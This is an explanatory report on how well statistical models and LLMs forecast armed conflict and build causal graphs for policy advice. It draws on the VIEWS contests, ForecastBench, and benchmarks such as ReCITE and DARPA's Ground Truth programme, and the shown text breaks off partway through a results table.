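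The organisers had designed a new score based on absolute error, with a penalty for getting the direction wrong, and every country-level model did worse on it than the no-change rule. The committee set that score aside and judged accuracy by squared error, on which some models beat the rule. Forecasting the average gives the lowest expected squared error, while forecasting the median gives the lowest expected absolute error, and for most countries in most months the median is no change. Suppose a peaceful country has a 10% chance of 10 deaths next month, a change of 2.4 on the contest's scale, and otherwise stays at zero. A model that has these odds exactly right forecasts the average change, 0.24. Its expected squared error is 0.52, compared with 0.58 for the no-change rule, but its expected absolute error is 0.43, compared with 0.24 for the rule.

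The winners were mostly flexible machine-learning models that used the history of violence or topics in the news. Averaging all the entries gave a better forecast than the typical entry, but the best individual models did even better. Nearly all the country-level models missed the outbreak in Tanzania in October 2020, when Islamic State violence spread across the border from Mozambique. The six-month test was also very short. In February 2021, events in Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique outweighed those in all the other countries combined.

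The committee also raised a problem that matters more for advice than the scores do. Models that forecast from past deaths and nearby fighting are of limited use to diplomats and aid agencies, who can hardly change either. One team did include peacekeeping, which governments control. Its model allowed for the effect of peacekeeping on ongoing conflicts and was among the best local models in places where deaths rose. But it may have done well only because the presence of a mission indicates that a place is dangerous, as in the invented table of 200 countries, so its accuracy doesn't measure what missions achieve.

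### Scoring a range of possible death tolls

For the second contest, 13 teams submitted 24 models in June 2024 to forecast deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. Some models covered every country in the world, others covered Africa and the Middle East in squares about 55 km wide, and a few did both. Because one year contains too few wars to compare the models reliably, the teams also produced forecasts for 2018 to 2023. Each year's forecasts used data up to October of the year before.

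This time the organisers asked for a range of possible death tolls with probabilities, instead of a single number. Nobody died in armed conflict in 87% of country-months, so the best single guess before most wars is close to zero. Giving the average toll doesn't solve the problem, because a country with a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths has the same average, 10, as a country where 10 people die every month. A ministry would want to treat the two countries very differently.

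The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. For every possible toll x, the forecast implies a probability F(x) that the actual toll will be x or lower. Once the actual toll y is known, the correct value is 0 for every x below y and 1 from y upwards. The score adds up the squared gaps between the two:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

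Here 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. As an example, suppose 100 people die in a country in one month out of ten and nobody dies in the others, and three forecasters each repeat their own forecast every month.

| Forecast | Score in a quiet month | Score in a month with 100 deaths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain peace | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% chance of 100 deaths | 1 | 81 | 9 |
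| 50% chance of 100 deaths | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In a quiet month, the second forecaster gave a 90% probability to a toll below 100 when the right answer was 100%. The gap is 0.1, and its square, 0.01, multiplied by the span of 100 deaths gives 1. In a violent month, the gap is 0.9, and the same calculation gives 81.

The correct probabilities score only a tenth better than a forecast of certain peace. A forecaster who warns of the danger can therefore have a CRPS only slightly better than that of one who sees none.

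The organisers added two secondary scores. The first depends only on the probability a model gave to the bracket containing the actual toll, such as 101 to 250 deaths. The second directly checks for overconfidence in a model's 90% ranges. It is the width of the range plus, if the actual toll falls outside, 20 times the distance from the toll to the nearest end of the range.

### The baseline in the lead

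One of the baselines, called Conflictology, is based on an old practice in weather forecasting. It takes a country's monthly death tolls from the last 12 months and gives each a probability of one in twelve. If nine of those months had no deaths and three had 5, 20 and 300, the forecast for every month of the coming year is a 75% chance of no deaths and about an 8% chance of each of the other tolls. It uses no information on politics, the economy or neighbouring countries, although one version for local squares includes data from adjacent squares.

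Hegre and colleagues scored it against three other simple rules for the years 2018 to 2023. These are the country-level results, where lower scores are better.

| Baseline | CRPS, 2018–2023 | CRPS, 2022 only |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 121.0 |
| The last month's toll continues | 158.2 | 131.0 |
| Random months from any country in the last 20 years | 56.2 | 120.3 |
| Conflictology | 49.4 | 124.0 |

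When a forecast is a single number, its CRPS is its distance from the true value. The score for "no deaths anywhere" is therefore the average number of deaths per country per month, about 57. Conflictology improved on this score by only 13%, and in 2022 it did slightly worse than "no deaths anywhere". This is because the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine produced nearly all of the largest errors. Conflictology did much better on the score for getting the size of the toll roughly right, with 0.65 against 1.59 for "no deaths anywhere". The rule that the last month will continue did badly mainly because of 2023, when its CRPS was 679. It had probably projected the very high death toll of October 2022, just before a truce in Ethiopia, onto every month of the next year.

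The more important test compared Conflictology with the teams' models on months that nobody had seen. In February 2025, according to PRIO, Conflictology ranked first at both the country and local levels. A Markov model, which treats conflict as moving between a few states, and a Bayesian statistical model were close behind at the country level. At the local level, the closest were tree-based machine-learning models from a team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. These standings were interim. Little more than half the window had passed, and the organisers planned a full evaluation after it closed, so the order may have changed. The organisers had added Conflictology after the contest began and did not treat it as an official benchmark, but two contestants, Simon Drauz and Friederike Becker, had already entered a model built on the same idea.

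Conflictology, a method anyone could run in a spreadsheet, was ahead of two dozen models after seven months. It does well because countries that have had 12 peaceful months nearly always stay peaceful, and because the recent past is a fair guide to how bad an existing war will be. But it gives those peaceful countries a 100% chance of peace, so it can't predict the onset of a conflict. Its forecast is also the same whether or not peacekeepers arrive, so it can't help a ministry decide whether to send them.

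In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, the Munich team (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) found that its models consistently beat a set of benchmarks based on conflict history in tests on 2018 to 2023, though by small margins. Fewer than 0.4% of the squares have any deaths in an average month, and the team used simulated data to argue that, with so many zeros, small margins reflect sizeable differences in quality. That seems right, since a useful warning and a forecast of certain peace scored almost the same in the example above.

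Another of their comparisons is less convincing because it leaves out the quiet cases, which favours whichever model predicts the most violence. When they ranked models country by country, the benchmarks had an advantage in peaceful countries, so they also compared the models only in countries and years with violence, where theirs clearly won. In the earlier example, the forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of 100 deaths has by far the best score in violent months but the worst score overall.

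Newer neural networks other than LLMs have also outperformed VIEWS forecasts in retrospective tests. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) describes one that uses only records of past deaths. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, gave their network many more inputs but found that slow-moving features of a country added little to short-term forecasts once the model included recent violence. Recent progress in this field seems to come more from better use of data on past violence than from better knowledge of what causes it.

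### LLMs and human forecasters

LLMs have much better results on general questions about world events. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Progress has been fast. An earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101.

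How well AI systems do against human forecasters depends partly on the type of question. ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents from the conflict monitor ACLED. AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that such questions suit LLMs because answering them involves looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. The other questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these in July.

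The test of equal accuracy for Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, which is compatible with parity but also with a modest lead for either side. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself lists the problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

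Another objection is that, on the prediction-platform questions, the systems receive the platform's current price, which is already a forecast by a crowd. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that, as of 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had done worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A system could thus score very well by copying the price, but the ministry has no such price for its question about peacekeepers.

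When humans and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time, humans stayed ahead for longer. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives results from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which matched a team of professionals against a team of the best bots. The bots' score relative to the professionals was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, where a negative score means the bots lost. Models have improved quickly since then, and the best systems could plausibly now match superforecasters on ForecastBench's mix of questions, but that wouldn't establish whether they can forecast wars.

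### LLMs and armed conflict

The published tests on armed conflict use older models, and the results are poor. The simplest test relies only on what an LLM learned in training. Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, had GPT-4 label the coming month in a country as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, and estimate the number of deaths. In Ethiopia, its labels were right 27% of the time, but labels worked out from its death estimates were right 73% of the time, so its answers to two nearly identical questions evidently disagreed. In Sudan, its labels were right 75% of the time, but precision averaged over the four labels was exactly a quarter of that figure, as it would be if the model gave the same label every month.

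Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, found the same pattern in a larger test. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024, had to predict whether deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The test had 660 cases from 22 countries, and deaths rose that much in 132 of them. Given only the country and the dates, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with little English-language news coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed all five escalations that occurred. The models seem to have sorted countries into violent and calm ones, which doesn't help predict when violence will rise.

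| Forecaster | F1 |
|---|---|
| Always predicts escalation | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 0.333 |
| Llama, country and dates only | 0.374 |
| Logistic regression on recent violence | 0.402 |
| GPT-4o, with recent event counts | 0.168 |
| Llama, with recent event counts | 0.252 |

The regression had an unfair advantage over the LLMs that saw only a name and dates, because it used 11 measures of recent violence. But when Nemkova gave the LLMs three months of event counts, they did worse. Even the regression did only a little better than a baseline that always issues a warning.

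*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, August 2026) gave the LLMs much more information. It used 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine between late 2023 and early 2026. For each case, the LLM received 60 days of conflict data, economic and social indicators, news topics and the scores of two machine-learning models. It then predicted whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of the two-week baseline, which happened in 65 cases (21%).

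The study tested whether making an LLM reflect on its first answer helps. Asking it to think again made little difference. The best method had Llama name the kind of uncertainty it faced, such as conflicting sources, and then gave it an instruction for that kind.

| Country | F1, single answer | F1, best method |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| Myanmar | 0.000 | 0.353 |
| Somalia | 0.427 | 0.475 |
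| Sudan | 0.233 | 0.373 |
| Ukraine | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| All five | 0.278 | 0.379 |

The reported gains leave out an important comparison, which is with always predicting escalation. With 65 escalations in 310 cases, that would give an F1 of 0.347. Llama's single answers scored lower, and the best method scored only slightly higher, with a 95% confidence interval (0.322 to 0.436) that includes the baseline. The scores also imply that about 22% of the alarms from single answers were right, which is about what random alarms would achieve, compared with about 26% for the best method. GPT-4o, asked once, caught one of the 65 escalations.

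The probabilities were no more informative. After Nemkova and Indukuri recalibrated the LLM's stated confidence, every method had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166. A forecaster who said "21%" every time would also score 0.166.

Nemkova and Indukuri also tried the method on 12 other countries, where its F1 was 0.280, compared with 0.260 for single answers. The difference was not significant. In five of those countries, including Belarus, Poland and Israel, every version scored zero. Escalations there were so rare that Nemkova and Indukuri doubt any system could have detected them reliably. But of the countries in the study, such countries are the most similar to places where a new war would be an onset.

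The conflict studies don't establish whether current LLMs can forecast conflict, because they tested neither the newer models nor the news search used by the systems at the top of ForecastBench. They do show that an LLM can have extensive knowledge of a war and recent data on it and still produce forecasts with almost no skill. None of the studies compares an LLM with VIEWS on the same countries and months, which would be the obvious test.

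### Why parity may not extend to new wars

A forecaster can score well on average across mixed questions without being able to foresee wars, because war onsets hardly affect the average. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions each ask whether war will break out in a different peaceful country, and it does in one of them. One forecaster gives that country a 20% chance of war and the other 49 a 2% chance each. Another gives all 50 a zero chance. If the two do equally well on the other 950 questions, the first forecaster's average Brier score is better by about 0.0003, a difference no leaderboard could detect on a test where a leading model scored about 0.1.

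Different forecasting questions may also require different skills. Looking up data and base rates works well for predicting next month's incidents in a country already at war. In a country with no recent violence, the same approach gives a forecast close to zero, which is nearly always right but doesn't help anticipate an outbreak. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters think AI is weakest on geopolitical questions where data is sparse and context matters. Superforecasters compete with AI, but the conflict studies give their opinion some support. Forecasters also have to revise their forecasts as news comes in, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites earlier research in which LLMs did so too little and inconsistently.

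Testing LLMs on past conflict onsets is difficult because their training data may include the outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* avoids this problem by using a war that began after all the models it tests were trained, which makes it a clean test of how they reason as a war unfolds. But a test on one war that is known to have happened can't measure how often the same models would have raised a false alarm elsewhere.

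A third contest that included LLM systems would provide better evidence. The systems would forecast every country every month, and the organisers would publish these forecasts in advance alongside those of VIEWS and Conflictology. They would also report a separate score for all countries that had been peaceful for at least 12 months, whether or not violence followed. Conflictology gives each of these countries a zero chance of war, so an LLM that beat it there, with few enough alarms that people could act on them, would have shown skill at predicting onsets.

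Such a contest would have to run for many years, since even the 21 onsets in the Task Force model's test decade left a wide margin of error. Counting any deaths in armed conflict after a quiet year as an onset would give a result sooner, but it would mostly measure skill at predicting small outbreaks that never become civil wars.

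## How AI systems build causal models, and how often the links are right

A forecast score is weak evidence of whether the causal model behind a piece of advice is correct. If an AI system draws its model as a graph, a ministry can check the model more directly by asking experts to compare each arrow with what they know. Each arrow is either a claim somebody made in a document, a plausible association an LLM learned in training, or an effect tested only in a simulated population.

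### How one wrong arrow changes the advice

In a hungry district, armed groups are attacking traders on the roads. A ministry can pay for food shipments or for road patrols, but not both. Its AI system draws a causal graph linking attacks, food prices and hunger. Attacks raise prices because traders stay away, and high prices cause hunger. Attacks also cause hunger directly, because farmers flee their fields.

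In this invented example, ten fewer attacks a month lower prices by 5% and directly save 1,000 people from hunger. Each 10% fall in prices saves another 4,000. Shipments would lower prices by 20%, saving 8,000 people. Patrols would prevent 30 attacks a month, saving 9,000 people, 3,000 of them directly and 6,000 through a 15% fall in prices. If the costs are equal, the ministry should choose patrols, but small changes to the graph change that answer.

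| Causal graph | Saved by shipments | Saved by patrols | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three arrows | 8,000 | 9,000 | Patrols |
| No arrow from attacks to hunger | 8,000 | 6,000 | Shipments |
| Prices affect attacks, not the reverse | 9,000 | 3,000 | Shipments |
| Attacks and prices affect each other | 12,000 | 12,000 | Neither |
| Shipments also cause attacks | 5,000 | 9,000 | Patrols |

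In the third row, expensive food drives young men to join the armed groups, and a 10% fall in prices prevents 5 attacks a month. In the fourth, attacks and prices form a feedback loop. Each pass round the loop adds a quarter of the previous pass's effect, so the total effect of either option is a third larger than the 9,000 it achieves on the first pass. In the last row, aid convoys attract looters, who carry out 10 more attacks a month.

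Some of these mistakes do much more harm than others. If the first graph is right and the AI system leaves out the arrow from attacks to hunger, the ministry chooses shipments and saves 8,000 people instead of 9,000. But if expensive food really causes the attacks and the AI system has drawn that arrow backwards, the ministry chooses patrols and saves 3,000 instead of 9,000.

As in the peacekeeping example, data from the district may not reveal which way the arrow between attacks and prices points.

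### Arrows from documents

World Modelers, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to speed up the building of such models. According to DARPA's *World Modelers* page, the programme aimed to produce analysis quickly enough to recommend specific actions that could avert crises, with numerical projections within weeks or even hours.

Part of the programme built models from text. *Eidos, INDRA, & Delphi* (Sharp, Pyarelal and colleagues, 2019) describes three programs that work in sequence. Eidos searches for causal sentences. In the paper's example sentence, "significantly increased conflict" in South Sudan forced many families to flee in 2017. Eidos finds the word "forced", labels the conflict as the cause and the families' flight as the effect, and records that the conflict has increased. It then matches the two phrases to the standard terms "conflict" and "human migration",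 and attaches the place and date.

INDRA collects these claims from many documents, merges those that mean the same thing and identifies contradictions. It also gives each claim a "belief" score, based partly on how often human checkers found that each of Eidos's rules had extracted claims correctly. A high score means that the claim probably matches what the documents say, but the documents may still be wrong. If ten aid reports copied the same mistaken claim from one another, its score would probably go up.

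Delphi turns the graph into a model that can run. It represents conflict by the number of violent incidents and migration by net migration, and takes starting values from public databases. It sets the strength of each arrow using a survey in which members of the public interpreted words like "significantly", rather than records of how many people fled when fighting increased. When Sharp and colleagues simulated a rise in conflict, the model forecast more migration. The range around that forecast reflected disagreement about what such words mean, so it would badly mislead anyone who took it for the uncertainty about South Sudan.

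MITRE, the programme's evaluator, examined a larger graph with about 20 factors. It liked being able to trace each arrow back to its source, and found the direction of the forecasts plausible given the sentences they were based on. But it found the way starting values and strengths were chosen somewhat opaque, and the model left out some of the uncertainty in the reading. The evaluation was qualitative, and Sharp and colleagues were still developing a numerical test that would run the models on past years and compare the results with what happened.

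Other parts of the programme were closer to conventional modelling. The American Institutes for Research (AIR), a non-profit, built 13 models of food security and conflict in East Africa from weather, economic and survey data, according to its *DARPA World Modelers* page. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, built a platform that combines models of farms, households and transport in the Horn of Africa. Users can simulate road closures or changes in fuel costs, according to CSIRO's *Linking agriculture household and transport modelling for national Food Security*. Columbia University's part ran from December 2018 to February 2022 and produced a research platform for analysts, according to Columbia Climate School's *A Symbiotic Agent-Based Network Platform Linking Expert Knowledge and Machine Learning*.

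Uncharted Software (2020) reported successful trials in Ethiopia of Causemos, its program for assembling causal graphs from thousands of documents. AIR says that USAID, the US aid agency wound down in 2025, used some of AIR's models to monitor food-security work. But nobody seems to have published a score for the programme's forecasts, or a check of what happened when somebody followed its advice. Use by an aid agency suggests that people found the models helpful, but it doesn't show that the models were accurate.

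Measuring the effect behind even one arrow in a causal graph can be difficult. *Assessing the Causal Impact of Humanitarian Aid on Food Security* (2023) used a causal graph to estimate how cash aid affects malnutrition. It found no significant effect nationally but found significant effects at the district level. It attributed the national result to a small sample, poor data and an imperfect causal graph. A ministry that saw only the national result couldn't tell whether the aid was ineffective or the graph was wrong.

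### Arrows from an LLM's training

An LLM can write causal claims without being given any documents. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) describes DEMOCRITUS, a system that prompts an LLM for thousands of such claims. The LLM lists subtopics of a subject, writes causal questions about each one, and answers in short statements such as "X reduces Y". Software then splits each statement into a cause, a relation and an effect, and combines the results into a graph.

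Mahadevan used an AI system to build a causal model of the decline of the Indus Valley civilisation, which a recent study had linked to long droughts. In the resulting chain, a warmer tropical Pacific reduces monsoon rain. Less rain lowers the river, which hampers trade by boat, and lasting water shortages eventually lead people to move away. Such a system can also list rival explanations, including disease, regional conflict and a change in the river's course.

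DEMOCRITUS would very likely produce all the arrows in the table for the hungry district, including those that contradict each other, and it has no way to choose among them. Mahadevan says the system doesn't test its claims against data or estimate the size of any effect, and compares it to a tool for reviewing literature.

The size of these graphs can also mislead, because a huge graph may consist largely of isolated claims. In one run, 90,016 statements yielded 54,514 concepts and 57,390 relations, so the average concept took part in only about two relations. One concept in a marketing example was "higher brand loyalty among followers by fostering consistent and relatable brand messaging", a phrase so specific that it will rarely match another.

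LLMs also draw diagrams for system dynamics, a field that models how feedback loops make a system grow, settle or collapse. A user describes a problem, and the LLM returns a diagram of factors joined by arrows. Each arrow has a plus sign if the two factors move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. Some arrows are claims taken from the user's description, while others are plausible associations the LLM added to fill gaps, and the diagram may not show which are which.

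### Arrows from simulated populations

Another approach is to have LLMs play the people. In the hungry district, LLM agents would play traders, farmers and fighters. A researcher would run the simulation many times with patrols and many times without, then compare hunger. Because the researcher decides which runs get patrols, nothing can confound the comparison. But it measures the effect of patrols on simulated people, so the ministry still has to ask whether real traders would react the same way.

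Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, argue that researchers have concentrated on whether simulations look realistic and have rarely specified what causal claims they support. Their invented example is an online forum with a bot that replies to the first uncivil message in a discussion. Without the bot, 30% of 1,000 simulated discussions turn into severe harassment. With it, 8% do. Writing p₁ for the first rate and p₀ for the second, they calculate two probabilities:

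necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73

sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 0.24

Of the 300 discussions that turn nasty without the bot, 220 (73%) would have stayed civil with it. Of the 920 that stay civil with the bot, the same 220 (24%) would have turned nasty without it. A moderator asking whether the lack of a bot caused a particular incident needs the first figure, while a designer deciding whether the bot is worth having is more interested in the second. Both figures assume that the bot never provokes anyone who would otherwise have stayed calm. If it sometimes does, they are lower bounds.

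Goyal and colleagues call such results "simulator-conditional", because they apply to the real world only if the simulated rates with and without the intervention are close to the real ones. Researchers can partly check this for online forums, where they have measured the effects of real bans and rule changes. They can also compare simulated participants in medical or social trials with the real trial, but they can rarely make such checks for a war-torn district.

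The experiment may also be circular. An LLM's simulated traders behave according to patterns in its training data. If that data includes many articles in which patrols reassure traders, the simulated traders will probably return to the roads. The experiment may then be just a more complicated way to get the same causal arrow that DEMOCRITUS would have produced directly.

Simulations can still help planners think. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulated a graduation ceremony with 12,278 LLM agents and let five emergency planners try out evacuations. An LLM chose each agent's destination and gave a reason, while ordinary software moved the crowd. The planners could change announcements, exits and the positions of staff, then ask agents why they had gone the wrong way. They discovered weaknesses in their plans. The paper presents the simulation as a shared environment for reasoning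 rather than a tool for prediction, which seems the right way to use it.

### Tests of the arrows

The simplest test is whether an LLM can turn a stated cause into the right arrow. In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) wrote 24 descriptions full of made-up nouns, so LLMs couldn't rely on what they already knew. Every sentence had a form like "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are", and the descriptions contained up to five overlapping loops. To pass, an LLM had to find every arrow with the right sign and add no others.

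OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o1 passed all 24 tests, while GPT-4o mini passed one. GPT-4o found every arrow but failed 14 tests because it got signs wrong. It made mistakes on sentences of the form "the fewer X, the fewer Y", where the sign should be a plus because both factors fall together. In the hungry district, that error would turn "the fewer the attacks, the lower the prices" into a claim that attacks lower prices. Using the numbers above, patrols would then seem to make 3,000 more people hungry.

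Newer models have largely solved this task for diagrams without numbers. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) tested seven models from Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Task | Number of tests | Tests passed, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the links stated in a text | 24 | 20 to 24 |
| Add stated links to an existing diagram | 8 | 5 to 8 |
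| Follow instructions on size, factors and loops | 18 | 12 to 16 |
| Include the links that experts consider essential | 3 | 0 to 1 |

The last task is the most relevant to advice. The LLM receives a short text about a real situation and has to draw a diagram that includes every factor and link experts consider essential. No model passed more than one of the three tests when the diagrams had no numbers, and the models passed one or two when the diagrams included them. Three tests are far too few to rank the models. A single missing link counts as failure, but extra arrows are ignored, so a diagram full of false links could pass.

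In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test called ReCITE. They collected 292 academic papers that each contained one main causal diagram, with 25 factors and 37 arrows on average. They removed the diagram and explicit references to it from each paper's text, then gave ten LLMs the remaining text and the number of factors and asked them to reconstruct the diagram. Another LLM judged the results, because the same factor can have several names.

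| Model | Average F1 | Arrow precision | Arrow recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.510 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.501 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.460 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.62 | 0.11 |

Recall is the share of the diagram's arrows that the LLM found, with more weight on the important ones. Precision is the share of the LLM's arrows that either the diagram or the text supports, which makes it a more lenient measure. Only 17–33% of the arrows that the LLMs drew matched one in the diagram. The LLMs mostly drew arrows that a reader could defend from the text but that the diagram leaves out.

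The arrow was reversed in under 1.1% of the matches. An AI system that builds the district's graph from reports is therefore much more likely to omit the arrow from attacks to hunger than to reverse the one between attacks and prices.

Even when Saklad and colleagues gave the LLMs the names of all the factors, Claude Opus 4.5 found only 54% of the arrows in the diagram, and only 58% of the arrows it drew were in the diagram. At that rate, it would find all three of the district's arrows only about 15% of the time, assuming its chance of finding each one was independent of the others.

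One example concerns farming in China's Qinba Mountains. The paper lists sunshine, rain and the area of farmland as the natural conditions for agriculture, and its diagram has an arrow from each of them to grain output. Rain appears in DeepSeek R1's reasoning, but its graph omits both rain and sunshine, and connects farmland to cash crops instead of grain. Someone using this graph to prepare for a drought would see no link between rain and the harvest.

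ReCITE measures agreement with a paper's causal diagram, which may itself be wrong. Recall is also low partly because about 12% of the factors in the diagrams didn't appear in the texts. F1 scores were roughly half as high for the texts that mentioned the fewest factors as for those that mentioned the most. Reports on a remote district probably omit a lot too, so this weakness would matter there.

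Even a correct arrow in a causal model doesn't give the size of the effect. Estimating that takes a study, and *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi et al., 2026) tested whether LLMs can design one. It took 744 published studies of real policies, gave LLMs the policy and its background, and asked for a study design, including the method, the comparison group and the factors to adjust for. The main test used 74 papers from 2025, to reduce the chance that an LLM had memorized the answer. GPT-5.1 did best of the 12 models, scoring 0.578 out of 1, but it scored only 49.3% on choosing the method.

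In 42 of the 74 papers, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome where a policy applied with the change elsewhere. Always choosing that method would have been right 57% of the time. If the score for method is plain accuracy, no LLM working alone did better than this, as the best, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 54%.

Shi and colleagues also built STRIDES, a team of LLM agents with separate roles such as theorist, programmer and critic. STRIDES raised GPT-5.1's total score to 0.665, but its method score rose only to 51.5%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, STRIDES reached 65% for method, so it can beat the simple rule. The benchmark scores designs, not results, so it doesn't test whether the LLMs would estimate an effect correctly.

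The strongest models available now are newer than those in these tests and may well do better, but it would be risky to assume so for every task. In Metcalf and Schoenberg's tests, the most recent and expensive models were not consistently the best, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest total for diagrams without numbers.

### Maps that people can argue with

A causal model can be useful even if some of its arrows are wrong. Metcalf and Schoenberg argue that people can use AI responsibly on social problems only if it builds explicit models, because these let people examine why it recommends one option over another. In the hungry district, an aid official who favours shipments and a general who favours patrols may disagree about whether expensive food causes attacks. The graph lets them see this disagreement, which a paragraph of confident advice would have hidden, and look for evidence on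 that link.

AI can also help people criticise a model. When Metcalf and Schoenberg gave LLMs seven flawed models to discuss, the LLMs explained the errors in five to seven of them. But when asked to fix the errors while building a model, they succeeded in at most three cases out of seven.

A causal diagram can hide weak links as effectively as fluent prose, because the same kind of line usually represents both an effect measured in a trial and a guess by an LLM. It is also easier to check the arrows in a diagram than to notice the ones that are missing. On ReCITE, about 85% of the arrows drawn by Claude Opus 4.5 had some support, but two-thirds of the arrows in the reference diagrams were absent. A ministry that checked the model's arrows one by one would have found most of them defensible without learning about the missing ones.

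Some gaps are likely to be systematic. Schoenberg and colleagues point out that LLMs learn little from people who write little online, such as indigenous communities and people in places with poor internet access. The farmers in the district may know that looters follow the aid convoys, but if nobody has written it down, an LLM is unlikely to include that link.

Both sides have a point, and a ministry can get much of the benefit while limiting the danger. It can require each arrow to be labeled as a claim from a document, an LLM's suggestion, a simulated result or a measured effect, and ask people in the district what is missing. It can then recalculate the advice with each doubtful arrow removed or reversed, as in the table at the start. The doubtful arrows matter less if the recommendation stays the same. Here, reversing the arrow between attacks and prices changes the recommendation, so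 the ministry should look for evidence on that arrow before paying for either patrols or shipments.

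## Tests in simulated societies whose causes are known

Nobody has the correct causal graph of a real country, so experts who check an AI system's causal links can only compare them with what they already believe. In a simulated society, the programmers know every cause because they wrote the rules. DARPA's Ground Truth programme used such societies to test social science methods. Over 30 months, some teams built four simulated societies, while others tried to work out the hidden rules, predict what would happen and recommend actions. The programme predates today's LLMs, but no later test seems to have scored all three tasks in the same societies.

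### Four worlds and nine tests

Naugle (2020), in *DARPA Ground Truth Program Overview*, lists the organisations that built the worlds.

| World | Builder | What its people did |
|---|---|---|
| Urban life | George Mason University | Moved between home, work, restaurants and leisure sites, made friends and could catch a disease |
| Financial governance | Raytheon BBN | Belonged to groups that competed for income, in regions with elections and policies |
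| Disaster response | University of Southern California | Tried to protect their own and their families' health from a hurricane |
| Geopolitical conflict | Wright State Research Institute | Lived through insurgency, food shortages and unrest in a state in crisis |

The simulated people differed from world to world. In the conflict world, their goals changed as events unfolded. *Groups, governance, and greed*, by Rager and colleagues (2021), explains that the financial world connected individuals, groups and society, so researchers had to consider effects at every level. *Disaster World* describes a model based on theories from social psychology. The builders wanted their worlds to be socially plausible but did not try to reproduce any real place.

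For each world, the builders drew the correct causal graph from their own code. If the program used income to calculate spending, for example, the graph had an arrow from income to spending.

Teams from the University of Chicago and Johns Hopkins University studied all four worlds. Neither team knew who had built the worlds, and for the first year neither knew about the other, according to the Chicago team's account, *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022). All messages went through a test team at Sandia National Laboratories. The researchers could ask what existed in a world, or request data by proposing a real research method, such as a survey, an interview or a randomised trial. The builders then ran the study on their simulated people and sent back the results.

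Each of the three rounds had three tests. In the "explain" test, the researchers drew a causal graph. In the "predict" test, they answered questions about the future, including what would happen if something changed. In the "prescribe" test, they chose actions to achieve a goal, and the builders carried them out in the simulation.

The organisers had planned to make the worlds more complex each round. In round 1 they limited the data, as in real research, which frustrated the researchers and led to disappointing scores. So in round 2 they kept the rules almost the same and supplied much more data. In round 3 they made the worlds more complex and gave the researchers all the data for the predict and prescribe tests.

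### Few correct arrows, but better advice

*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, by Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2023), gives the scores. The last three columns of this table show the average scores across both teams and all scored worlds.

| Score | Range | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors named that were real | 50–100% | 78% | 70% | 72% |
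| Real factors found | 6–62% | 36% | 35% | 37% |
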